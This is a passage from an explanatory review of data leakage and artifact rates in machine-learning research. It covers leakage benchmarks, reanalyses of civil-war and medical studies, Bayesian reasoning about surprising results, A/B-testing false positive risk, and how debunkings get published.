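| Filling gaps with medians from all data | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.000 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of positive cases in it. If a postcode has two residents and one of them is in the test set, that person's label counts for half of the number given to the model. In a separate test with logistic regression, Sharma found that the leak added 0.059 when each category had about two rows and 0.006 when it had fifty.

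The two studies agree well. Both found almost no effect from scaling and effects of a few hundredths from leaks that involve the answers. For target encoding, Roth's average was 0.021 and Sharma's was 0.024. Their figures for feature selection look different, but Sharma had added at least 150 columns of random noise to every dataset, so Roth's 0.018 for tables with many columns is the fairer comparison.

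Judging whether a leak could explain a particular result requires knowing the spread of its effects as well as the average. In Sharma's benchmark, target encoding added 0.098 to the AUC on a survey about extramarital affairs but nothing on a dataset of wines, where the clean AUC was already 0.997 and could barely rise.

### Images

Neither benchmark covers images or text, and the effects can be far larger for images. A brain scan is a stack of flat slices, and neighbouring slices of one brain look almost the same. Researchers who shuffle all the slices before splitting them into training and test sets therefore test the model on people whose scans it was trained on. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* compared this with splitting by person in models that detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Splitting by slice raised accuracy by 25 to 45 percentage points on larger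 datasets and by 40 to 55 on smaller ones. The team then assigned the diagnoses at random, leaving nothing to learn. Splitting by person gave 50% accuracy, the level expected by chance. Splitting by slice still gave 95%, which shows that the leak alone can produce almost any result claimed in such a study.

Copied rows added only a few hundredths to scores in the tables, probably because most test rows had no copy in the training data. With scan slices, nearly every test slice closely resembles one in the training data. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* reports that 874 of its 960 test slices (91%) had a near-identical training slice. The dataset carried no patient identifiers, so the team could not split by person and calls its scores an upper bound. It is hard to rule out that other studies also put the same person's images in both training and test data. In a 2026 review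 of AI for Alzheimer's disease, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, about 31% of the studies used slices or patches of scans, and few of the deep-learning studies among them reported keeping each person's images on one side of the split.

### Removing leaks from published studies

Civil-war prediction is the best-documented case of researchers correcting published results. Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers and kept the 12 that met three criteria: predicting civil war, testing models on separate data, and sharing complete code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. They then repeated each of those four analyses without the leak, changing as little else as possible.

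Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) had the most severe leak. They trained a random forest on one dataset of countries and years and tested it on another, in which over 95% of the values were missing. Of the model's 90 variables, 70 had no values at all in the test data. They filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the rest of the data. They imputed the training and test data together and included the outcome, war or peace, among the inputs, so the imputed test values contained information about the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

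Kapoor and Narayanan explained how this favoured the random forest. The real values for agricultural exports as a share of the economy overlapped heavily between war and peace, while the imputed values in the training data formed two separate clusters. A random forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values, but logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so it can only learn that war becomes steadily more likely or steadily less likely as the value rises.

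Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had already imputed, and split it into their own training and test sets. Only 17% of the values had been imputed, but these still revealed the outcome. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake by including 17 input variables that were affected by civil war or recorded it directly, such as the number of ongoing civil wars according to other datasets.

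| Paper | Best complex model, reported → corrected | Best logistic regression, reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.990 → 0.974 | 0.987 → 0.972 |

The scores are AUCs except in the last row. After correction, complex models had no meaningful advantage in any of the four papers. In Wang's paper, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and became a small deficit when Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. In the data used by Kaufman and colleagues, no model did better than a rule that predicts war if there was a war the year before. That rule was right 97.5% of the time.

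The corrected figure of 0.64 for Muchlinski and colleagues is a poor measure of what a random forest can do. Kapoor and Narayanan had to use different imputation software because the original program could not fill an entirely empty column, and they do not endorse testing a model on data that is 95% missing. The reanalysis does show that the evidence for the forest's advantage came from the leak.

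Reading the papers had not exposed these errors, and rerunning the code to check the reported numbers would not have either. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the code, the scores for three of the four papers came out almost the same, and the ranking of the models in the fourth did not change. They found the leaks by reading the code line by line. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues had already missed the problem, and one of them, Wang's paper, repeated it.

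Leakage was enough to overturn the claim in all four papers, but this is weaker evidence than four independent cases would be. Three of the leaks came from the same imputation, so there were only two independent mistakes. The claims were also unusually fragile because each was a comparison between models. A leak that raises both models' scores equally explains none of the gap between them, but if the gap is small, a leak that slightly favours one model can explain all of it. Kaufman and colleagues relied on a difference of 0.003. The share of claims overturned is lower elsewhere. For example, seven of the ten equation-solver papers lost their advantage against a stronger baseline.

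The civil-war papers also show that flaws with the same name can have very different effects. Filling in missing values using all the data changed the AUC by −0.001 in Sharma's benchmark, and by about 0.30 for the random forest of Muchlinski and colleagues. Sharma removed 20% of the values at random and filled each gap with the column's median, without using the outcome labels. Muchlinski and colleagues used the labels to fill in nearly the whole test set. An auditor who records both as "imputed before splitting" loses the most important difference between them.

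When a study has several flaws, they have to be corrected separately to find out which one produced the result. Kapoor and Narayanan did this for Kaufman and colleagues, who had used leaked variables and had also replaced missing values with zeros and chosen their cut-offs oddly. Correcting the other two flaws as well left the best complex model's accuracy at 0.974, so the leaked variables were responsible for the difference. The software package *bioLeak* (2026) includes a similar comparison on gene data from 2,015 ovarian-cancer samples. Its clean and leaky analyses differed in the split, feature selection and leaked variables, so the comparison includes intermediate runs to separate the effect of the split from that of the other two.

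### Discounting an audit rate

Suppose 100 papers use tabular data and claim to beat the previous best AUC, and an audit finds flaws in 50 of them. We can then sort the flawed papers by their most serious flaw and give each flaw a probability that it could account for the claimed gain. The probabilities below are invented, but guided where possible by Roth's and Sharma's measurements.

| Most serious flaw | Papers | Gain of 0.03, 2,000 rows | Gain of 0.20, 2,000 rows | Gain of 0.20, 100 rows |
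|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all data | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing models on test data | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Copying rare cases before the split | 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A variable that reveals the answer | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Expected artifacts per 100 papers** | | **25** | **9** | **15** |

For a gain of 0.03 on 2,000 rows, the calculation is 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.9 = 25, so the audit rate of 50% becomes an artifact rate of 25%. For a gain of 0.20, the artifact rate is 9%, because a leak worth 0.005 cannot explain a gain that large and choosing models on test data rarely can. If the studies had only 100 rows each, luck and copied cases could produce larger gains, and the rate would rise to 15%.

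A flaw accounts for a surprising result if it explains enough of the gain that the rest would not have surprised specialists. For example, if a gain of 0.20 is surprising but a gain of 0.05 would not have been, a leak worth 0.15 is enough. The probabilities for large gains should therefore be somewhat higher.

The row for variables that reveal the answer is the least certain, because neither benchmark measured this kind of leak and its effect can range from negligible to a perfect score. This row contributes 8 of the 9 expected artifacts in the middle column, so if its probability were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the total would fall from 9 to 5. An auditor with time to check only a few papers should start with the ones with this kind of leak.

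The calculation also assumes that each flaw is equally common among large and small gains, which is probably false because a severe leak can itself produce a large gain. It also applies only to tabular data. If ten of the papers had classified brain scans and split them by slice, the probability for those ten would be close to 1 even for a gain of 0.20, and almost all would count as artifacts.

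## How much a surprising result raises the chance of a flaw

Audits sample ordinary papers, and most ordinary papers report nothing remarkable. Getting from an audit rate to a rate for surprising results takes one more number, the likelihood ratio of surprise. This is how many times more often artifacts surprise informed people than genuine results do:

odds of an artifact given surprise = ordinary odds of an artifact × likelihood ratio of surprise

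Suppose an audit of 100 papers finds serious flaws in 30, and assume for the moment that each flaw accounts for its paper's result. If 40% of artifacts and 10% of genuine results surprise specialists, then 12 of the 30 artifacts and 7 of the 70 genuine results are surprising. A surprising result therefore has a 12 in 19 chance of being an artifact, or 63%, compared with 30% across all the papers. Because artifacts are four times as likely as genuine results to surprise specialists, the odds that a result is an artifact rise fourfold when it is surprising, from 30:70 to 120:70.

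| Ordinary artifact rate | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

The adjustment applies only to a rate of flaws among ordinary papers. If the rate already comes from surprising results, such as classifiers with an unusually high AUC, multiplying it counts the surprise twice.

### Why the ratio usually exceeds 1

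Data leakage mostly raises scores. Other errors can lower them, but researchers probably look harder for a bug when a result disappoints them, so the errors that get published tend to be ones that raise scores.

Even a modest leak can greatly change which results look surprising. Suppose 1,000 teams try to predict a disease. Without flaws, their AUCs would follow a bell curve centred on 0.75, with about two-thirds between 0.70 and 0.80. Specialists know this and regard anything above 0.85 as surprising. In 300 of the studies, a leak adds 0.05 to the AUC, near the upper end of the average effects Roth measured.

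AUCs exceed 0.85 in 2.3% of the sound studies (16 of 700) and 15.9% of the flawed ones (48 of 300), a ratio of about 7. Of the 64 surprising results, 48 (75%) therefore contain a leak. Seven of those 48 would have exceeded 0.85 even without the leak. The other 41, or 64% of the surprising results, are artifacts. If specialists were surprised only by AUCs above 0.90, the ratio would rise to about 17.

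Selection can raise the share of flawed results further. Laboratories publish their best models and journalists write about the most striking papers, so the results most people see are not a random sample. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that the best performer in randomised experiments tends to have a high score partly because of chance, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Reporting the best of ten random seeds inflates a score in the same way.

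The winner's curse applies to flaws as well as luck. Suppose ten teams work on the same problem, each has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and any team that makes one outscores every team that doesn't. The top result is sound only if all ten teams avoid mistakes, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The top result is therefore flawed 65% of the time, even though on average only one of the ten results is flawed. With three teams the figure is 27%, and with thirty it is 96%. In practice, flawed results don't always score highest, so these figures are upper limits.

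### Evidence from published studies

Few audits record how surprising each result was, so most evidence for the ratio comes from comparing the claims or scores of flawed and sound studies. Among the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan checked, only the four with leakage had claimed that complex models beat simpler ones. This suggests a high ratio, but the evidence is limited because those four papers contained only two independent mistakes.

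In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) reviewed a larger sample of 19 studies and scored each for leakage. A study received two points if its inputs included a measurement that doctors use to define the disease, such as blood creatinine. It could receive up to two more for close substitutes for those measurements, and another two for information from after the diagnosis. The 14 studies with three points or more had an average accuracy of 95.5%, while the five with fewer averaged 80.2%. The difference has a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 24 percentage points.

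The ratio would be roughly 8 if the accuracies in each group followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, because about 79% of the high-leakage studies and 10% of the low-leakage ones would then exceed 90% accuracy. But five low-leakage studies are too few to establish how often sound work scores that high. Even if none of the five had exceeded 90%, the true share could be as high as 45%, and the ratio could be less than 2.

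The two groups also used different data. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same public dataset of 400 patients from India, and none of the low-leakage studies did. If those patients are easy to classify, the dataset would explain part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues' own experiment suggests that difficulty matters. They trained four types of model with and without the leaky diagnostic measurements. The models were already 92.5% to 97.5% accurate without the measurements, and 98.75% to 100% accurate with them. The average gain was about four percentage points, far less than the 15 that separated the two groups of studies, although models that start so high have little room to improve. If specialists find 90% accuracy surprising, every model in this experiment qualifies with or without the leak, so the ratio is 1. If their threshold is 98%, all the leaky models qualify and none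 of the clean ones do.

*Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) also found that easy data can produce very high scores. Preprocessing all the patients' data together changed average accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points, and the study attributes its near-perfect scores mainly to laboratory and urine tests closely related to the diagnosis. Hossain and colleagues would count some of these tests as leakage. The disagreement is partly about what the models are for. A model that uses creatinine may be good at confirming kidney disease, but its accuracy is weak evidence that a computer can find the disease before the usual tests do.

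*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Many of the training sets and benchmarks come from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, which gives every patient an identifier. Zhang and colleagues used the identifiers to check how many of a benchmark's patients also appeared in each model's training data. The table shows their results for the SlideBench benchmark.

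| Model | Reported accuracy | Test patients also found in training data |
|---|---|---|
| MLLM-HWSI | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| SlideChat | 81.2% | 0% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 46.5% | 94.3% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 40.2% | 0% |
| WSI-VQA | 27.6% | 10.4% |

The two highest-scoring models had heavy overlap, as did the top model on a second benchmark. But SlideChat scored almost as high with no detected overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored poorly despite having the most overlap. Two of the three models with heavy overlap scored above 80%, compared with one of the other three, a ratio of 2. If SlideChat had scored two points lower, the ratio would have been infinite, so six models are too few for a precise estimate.

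Zhang and colleagues also ran WSI-LLaVA on SlideBench and compared its accuracy on patients in its training data with its accuracy on other patients. This removes differences in difficulty between benchmarks, though some patients may still be harder than others. Accuracy was higher for patients in the training data in all four comparisons, by 3.4 to 7.5 points. The largest gap rests on only 14 cases from outside the training data. Even in the comparison with the most data, which had 325 cases from the training data and 58 from outside it, the gap of 3.8 points has a margin of error of more than 13 points either way. The comparisons also share patients, since one includes all the endometrial cancer patients who make up another. Overlap with the training data may well inflate these scores, but gaps of this size would not explain why some models score twice as high as others.

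A leak may cause no surprise if a whole field shares it. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested ten types of model on health-survey data. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89, the usual figure in earlier work. Without two inputs that reflected an existing diagnosis, every model fell to about 0.84. The inflated score would have surprised nobody, and a team that avoided the leak might have thought its model had failed. In a field like this, an unremarkable score is not evidence of a sound study, and the likelihood ratio of surprise could even be below 1.

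### Twyman's law and false positive risk

Online controlled experiments, or A/B tests, provide better numbers. A company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen users and compares how many of them click or buy. Large companies run thousands of these tests and record the failures as well as the successes, so they can calculate rates over all their tests. People who run A/B tests often cite Twyman's law, which holds that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong".

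Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use companies' past success rates to calculate the false positive risk, the probability that a statistically significant improvement reflects no real effect:

false positive risk = (α × π) / (α × π + power × (1 − π))

Here π is the share of ideas that have no effect, α is the probability that such an idea passes the test by luck, and power is the probability that a useful idea passes. At Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, about 10% of ideas succeed, so of 1,000 ideas, 100 work and 900 don't. With a power of 80%, 80 of the useful ideas pass. At the usual threshold for significance, 2.5% of the useless ideas, or 22.5, also pass as improvements. The false positive risk is the share of passing ideas that are useless, which is 22.5 out of 102.5, or 22%. The same calculation gives 5.9% at Microsoft, where a third of ideas succeed,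 and 26.4% for Airbnb's search team, where 8% do. The success rates are estimates, but Berman (2021) similarly estimated that about one in five significant effects in website tests are truly null.

These risks apply to significant results in general. For a surprising one, Kohavi and colleagues discuss a test of two landing pages. Three of 82 visitors to the old page took the desired action, compared with 12 of 75 visitors to the new one, an improvement that the published report gave as 337%. The p-value was 0.009, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 1% of tests of two equally good pages. But Kohavi and colleagues had been involved in tens of thousands of tests and had never seen an improvement anywhere near that size. They calculate that a test with about 80 visitors per page has only a 3% chance of detecting a real improvement of 10%. A useless change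 has a 2.5% chance of passing, so a pass says almost nothing about whether the new page is better. Even with Microsoft's high success rate, the false positive risk is 63%:

(0.025 × 0.67) / (0.025 × 0.67 + 0.03 × 0.33) = 0.63

A reader objected in a comment on the paper that 80 visitors would be plenty if the new page really improved the rate by 337%. Kohavi replied that companies have to calculate power before the test, and that improvements above 5% are rare. The 63% therefore depends on how large experienced people expect real improvements to be, and would be lower if large improvements were common.

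Those expectations were roughly right in a later case. A 2023 study of 919 website visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites, each with 1.9 to 2.9 million users. The estimated increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Before any of the three results were available, the team had polled practitioners about the likely effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median prediction was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%.

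The same project has now repeated eight tests, covering rounded buttons and three other design changes. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that all eight effects were much smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. The organisers chose which claims to test, so these eight tests can't establish how often surprising results in general are overstated.

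Bugs, as well as luck, can produce extreme figures. When the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried rounded corners on its appeal for donations, the estimated effect was a 15% fall. Its staff found this implausible and consulted a statistician. A bug had disrupted the even split between the two versions, so at times all the data came from one of them.

### When extreme results are real

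Twyman's law is less reliable where a few ideas have very large effects. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, found this pattern at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most changes there do almost nothing, but a few have far larger effects than a bell curve would predict (a "fat-tailed" distribution). They conclude that a small apparent gain at Bing is probably luck, whereas an extreme one is much more likely to be real than lucky.

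Their model accounts for chance but not for bugs. A typical Bing test has about 20 million users, so chance almost never produces a huge effect. Whether to believe one then depends on how often real effects are that large and how often bugs produce apparent effects of that size.

The same applies to machine learning. In the example of the 1,000 disease-prediction studies, the ratio rose from 7 to 17 when specialists set a higher bar, because very high genuine scores are extremely rare on a bell curve. If the field has occasional breakthroughs, a leak that adds 0.05 to a score makes little difference to which results are the most extreme, and the ratio falls back towards 1. But some leaks are much larger and can also produce extreme results, as with the brain-scan models that scored 95% on randomly assigned diagnoses.

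### When experts expect too little

Surprise depends on the observer as well as the result. If specialists underestimate a fast-moving technology, genuine results will surprise them too. Suppose the 1,000 teams now use a better method, which raises the average AUC they would get without flaws from 0.75 to 0.85. The leaks are the same as before, but specialists haven't noticed the improvement and are still surprised by anything above 0.85.

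| | Specialists are up to date | Specialists are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sound studies that surprise them, out of 700 | 16 | 350 |
| Flawed studies that surprise them, out of 300 | 48 | 252 |
| Likelihood ratio of surprise | 7 | 1.7 |
| Surprising results with a flaw | 75% | 42% |
| Surprising results that are artifacts | 64% | 17% |

The share of artifacts falls more steeply than the share of flawed studies because many flawed studies would now have surprised the specialists even without the leak. The objection is therefore correct, and it can matter more than the choice of audit rate. But a surprising study is still more likely than an ordinary one to contain a leak.

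Past forecasts can show which column is closer to the truth. The practitioners who predicted a tiny effect from rounded buttons were about right, so they had good reason to suspect an increase of 55%. But radiologists thought a model could hardly predict a patient's race from an X-ray, and Thomas Bloom did not expect AI to settle the unit distance problem so soon. If results that later held up have regularly exceeded a group's written forecasts, the ratio for that group's surprise should be closer to 1. This is most likely to matter for frontier models, where genuine surprises are most frequent.

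Some results are suspicious however fast the technology improves. Suppose two pathologists agree on 85% of slides, and a model trained on one pathologist's diagnoses matches that pathologist on 99% of new slides. Greater skill at diagnosing the disease wouldn't explain why the model reproduces that pathologist's mistakes. It has probably learned something specific to that person, such as the pen marks they leave on slides they consider cancerous.

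## Which artifacts get found and reported, and which do not

People learn that a published result was an artifact only if somebody checks it, finds the cause and publishes the finding. Cases drop out at each step, and not at random, so the share of artifacts among published verdicts can be far above or below the true share.

### Where cases drop out

Research teams catch some artifacts before publication. Suppose they obtain 1,200 surprising results, 600 of them artifacts, and catch 200 of the artifacts themselves. The artifact rate is then 50% for a researcher looking at a fresh result, but 40% among the 1,000 that teams go on to publish. A rate taken from published studies is therefore too low for a result that nobody has yet tried to break. The same applies if an AI company announces its model's correct proofs but not the wrong ones that its staff threw out. (Teams that shelve genuine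 results because they can't believe them push the published rate up instead.)

Many published results are never checked, so an estimate of the artifact rate depends on which ones critics choose to check. They tend to pick results that look odd or have attracted attention. For example, the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a study that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. *Scientific American* and *Axios* had both covered the study before the newsletter's writers found that it suffered from leakage. If odd or famous results are artifacts more often than others, the rate among checked results will be higher than the rate among all results. But critics also need data and code. If careless teams share less of these, their artifacts are harder to check, which makes the estimate too low.

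A check can also be inconclusive. Later work showed that an equation in an influential OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback was only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that they know of nobody who has checked whether the correction changes the paper's results. Other claims are too vague to test. The researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private, came with no definition of "private", so nobody could write a paper claiming to break it. Inconclusive checks probably lower the recorded rate of artifacts, because exposing an artifact usually requires finding its cause, while confirming a genuine result only requires reproducing it.

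Critics who do reach a verdict may not publish it. Confirmations are rarely novel enough to interest a conference. Debunkings can go unpublished too. In a case described by Schaeffer and colleagues, a researcher found that a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter, thinking the field would not value a paper about it. The recorded rate of artifacts is too high if confirmations go unpublished more often than debunkings, and too low if the reverse is true.

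Finally, readers may not notice a published debunking. The journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper. Anyone who estimates the artifact rate from cases they have heard of will count the few famous debunkings and miss ones like this.

### A model with 1,000 results

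Suppose teams publish 1,000 surprising results, of which 400 are artifacts. Critics check a random fifth of them, made up of 80 artifacts and 120 genuine results. They expose 40 of the artifacts, reach no verdict on the other 40, and confirm all 120 genuine results. The share of artifacts among published verdicts depends on which of these verdicts the critics publish.

| What critics publish | Debunkings | Confirmations | Artifacts among published verdicts |
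|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Every debunking, a tenth of confirmations | 40 | 12 | 77% |
| A tenth of debunkings, a tenth of confirmations | 4 | 12 | 25% |

The true artifact rate is 40% in every row. Publishing a tenth of everything gives the same 25% as publishing everything, because it reduces debunkings and confirmations by the same proportion. That figure is too low only because the checks missed 40 artifacts. If critics published every debunking but only half the confirmations, this bias would cancel the one from missed artifacts and the published rate would be 40%, but nobody could tell this from the publications. A change in publishing habits can also triple the apparent rate when the quality of the research stays the same.

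### What the verdicts prove without assumptions

Published verdicts put lower and upper bounds on the artifact rate without any assumptions about the other results. In the case where critics publish every debunking and a tenth of confirmations, there are 40 known artifacts, 12 confirmed results and 948 results with no published verdict. The artifact rate is 4% (40 in 1,000) if all 948 are genuine, and about 99% (988 in 1,000) if they are all artifacts.

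The gap between these bounds always equals the share of results without a published verdict, which here is almost 95%. Publishing the other 108 confirmations would lower the upper bound only to 88%, because critics never checked 800 of the results and reached no verdict on another 40. Both bounds also depend on every published verdict being correct.

Assuming that between 20% and 60% of the 948 missing results are artifacts narrows the overall rate to between 23% and 61%, but that range comes almost entirely from the assumption rather than the 52 verdicts. If critics instead reached a verdict on every result in a random sample of 100, they would know the rate to within about ten percentage points.

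### Verification bias and reweighting

Critics mainly check results that already look suspicious, rather than choosing at random, as assumed in the model. Applying the artifact rate among checked results to all results would therefore probably overestimate how common artifacts are. Medical researchers call this error verification bias. Doctors take biopsies mainly from patients with abnormal scans, so the cancer rate is much higher among biopsied patients than among everyone who had a scan.

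Suppose 200 of the 1,000 results look suspicious and 800 look ordinary. Critics check 100 of each and, to keep the example simple, always reach the right verdict.

| | Suspicious-looking | Ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | 200 | 800 |
| Artifacts among them | 160 | 240 |
| Results that critics check | 100 | 100 |
| Artifacts that critics find | 80 | 30 |
| Probability of a check | 1/2 | 1/8 |
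| Weight of each checked result | 2 | 8 |

Critics find 110 artifacts in 200 checks, a rate of 55%. The correction is to weight each checked result by one divided by its probability of being checked. Each suspicious-looking result then stands for two and each ordinary-looking one for eight:

(80 × 2 + 30 × 8) / (100 × 2 + 100 × 8) = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

Reweighting works only if critics are equally likely to check artifacts and genuine results that look equally suspicious. Tip-offs can break that condition. Suppose colleagues of careless teams warn critics, who therefore check 20% of the ordinary-looking artifacts but only 9% of the ordinary-looking genuine results. They now find 48 artifacts instead of 30 among their 100 ordinary-looking cases. That makes 128 artifacts in 200 checks, or 64%. Reweighting lowers the figure to 54%, still well above the true 40%, because the weights account for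 how a result looks but not for what critics had heard about it.

Every kind of result must also have some chance of being checked. If critics checked only four of the 800 ordinary-looking results, each would represent 200 results, and a single verdict would move the estimate by 20 percentage points. If they checked none, no weighting could correct the estimate.

The same method can correct for selective publication. If critics publish every artifact they find but only a tenth of their confirmations, counting each published confirmation ten times changes the estimate from 40 artifacts in 52 verdicts to 40 in 160, or 25%. The method can't account for artifacts that the checks missed. No one records how likely a machine-learning paper was to attract a critic, or how likely the critic was to publish, so the weights for most debunkings would be guesses. Auditors who draw papers at random, as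 Destefanis and colleagues did for software defect prediction, avoid this problem because they set the selection probabilities themselves.

### A place to publish refutations

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the largest conferences offer no proper way to correct a paper. These conferences have no permanent editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction, and they can't compel anyone to withdraw one. One conference, ICLR, allows public comments during review, but the comments have little influence. In one case, by Schaeffer and colleagues' account, a commenter showed that a submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The official handling the paper rejected it, but others overruled the rejection, and the conference gave the paper a distinction. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that there are probably two sides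 to each of their anecdotes.

One proposal would add a "Refutations and Critiques" track to the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers would judge a submission on its rigour and on the influence of the work it criticised. The researchers whose work was criticised could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to their paper.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) supply a sample submission, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. It examines the paper that introduced min-p, a sampler, which is a rule for picking each next word from the probabilities a language model gives. The min-p paper had the 18th-highest review scores at ICLR 2025 and claimed that min-p made text both better and more varied than the usual samplers did. Human raters had scored text from min-p and two older samplers, but the min-p paper left out all the scores for one of the older samplers, a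 third of the total. It also relied on a single statistical test that pooled every setting, including one in which the other older sampler ran with a badly chosen value.

Schaeffer and colleagues focused on the settings meant to produce varied text, where min-p was supposed to excel. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each of two other samplers on quality and diversity at three levels of randomness. Min-p was significantly better in five tests, but in only one after they corrected for the chance of false positives across 12 tests. This doesn't prove that the samplers are equally good, because 53 sets of ratings may be too few to detect a small difference. But the min-p paper's data do not support its claim that min-p scored higher "across all settings".

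Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the samplers on school-level mathematics problems, trying the same number of settings for each, and found no consistent advantage for min-p. In another of the original comparisons, the min-p team had tried about twice as many settings for its own sampler as for one rival and ten times as many as for the other, which favours min-p even if it is no better. The team responded to the criticism with a new study using human raters, in which Schaeffer and colleagues also found no advantage. The mathematics tests alone took about 6,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, so few critics could check many papers this thoroughly.

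Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that conferences already accept some refutations and even give some of them prizes. They still see a need for a special track because reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to it. They consider it impractical to stop flawed papers earlier through better peer review. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and its unpaid reviewers have only weeks to examine them. They say the track should have strict criteria and let the original researchers respond, to address the worry that it would attract nit-picking and feuds.

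Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of exchange with the original researchers to catch such mistakes.

The case for a conference track for critiques rests largely on anecdotes, as its proponents acknowledge, because peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques is scarce. Their examples of contested work include two papers that won awards at the ICML conference and two from *Nature*. These show that prestigious papers can attract serious challenges, but they don't show how often such papers are wrong. Famous papers already attract more critics, and a track that rewarded attacks on influential work would strengthen that bias.

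A refutations track could also make the published artifact rate less accurate. In the model of 1,000 results, suppose critics at first publish a tenth of both their debunkings and their confirmations. If a new track then published every debunking, the published artifact rate would rise from 25% to 77%, while the true rate stayed at 40%. Readers would benefit from learning about 36 more artifacts, but they could easily conclude that research had become much worse.

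Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS has since adopted something narrower. The conference's *MLRC 2026* announces that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which since 2018 has invited researchers to repeat published work, is an official track of the December 2026 meeting in Sydney. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and will not appear in the conference proceedings. They must also concern work published since 2025, which excludes Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers. Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. NeurIPS has also broadened its datasets track to cover research on evaluation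 itself, including audits and stress tests.

The reproducibility track is better for estimating a base rate than a track for refutations alone, because it invites confirmations and partial successes as well as failures. If it made confirmations and refutations equally likely to be published, the published rate in the model would stay at 25% but be based on more cases, and the only remaining error would come from artifacts that the checks missed.

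### The cancer microbiome study

The study that claimed to identify cancers by their microbes appeared in *Nature* in March 2020, and Gihawi and colleagues published their re-analysis in October 2023. The study had over 600 citations by the time the error came to light, according to AI Snake Oil. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that *Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024, and that it had been key to founding a biotechnology company.

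In the decisive test, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which the original sequence counts were all zero, so the counts contained nothing that could distinguish one cancer from another. They then replaced each zero with the value that the original team's processing had given it, and trained classifiers with that team's code. Across 32 types of cancer, the typical classifier correctly identified 94% of samples of its target cancer and ruled out 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published versions.

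Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because many of the microbes made no sense in human disease. The most important one for identifying a cancer of the adrenal gland was a virus that infects shrimp. If the processing error had linked the cancers to common gut bacteria instead, critics would have had less reason to look. Gihawi and colleagues could also download the original data and code, which is often impossible. Artifacts that produce plausible explanations from private data are therefore probably under-represented among debunkings.

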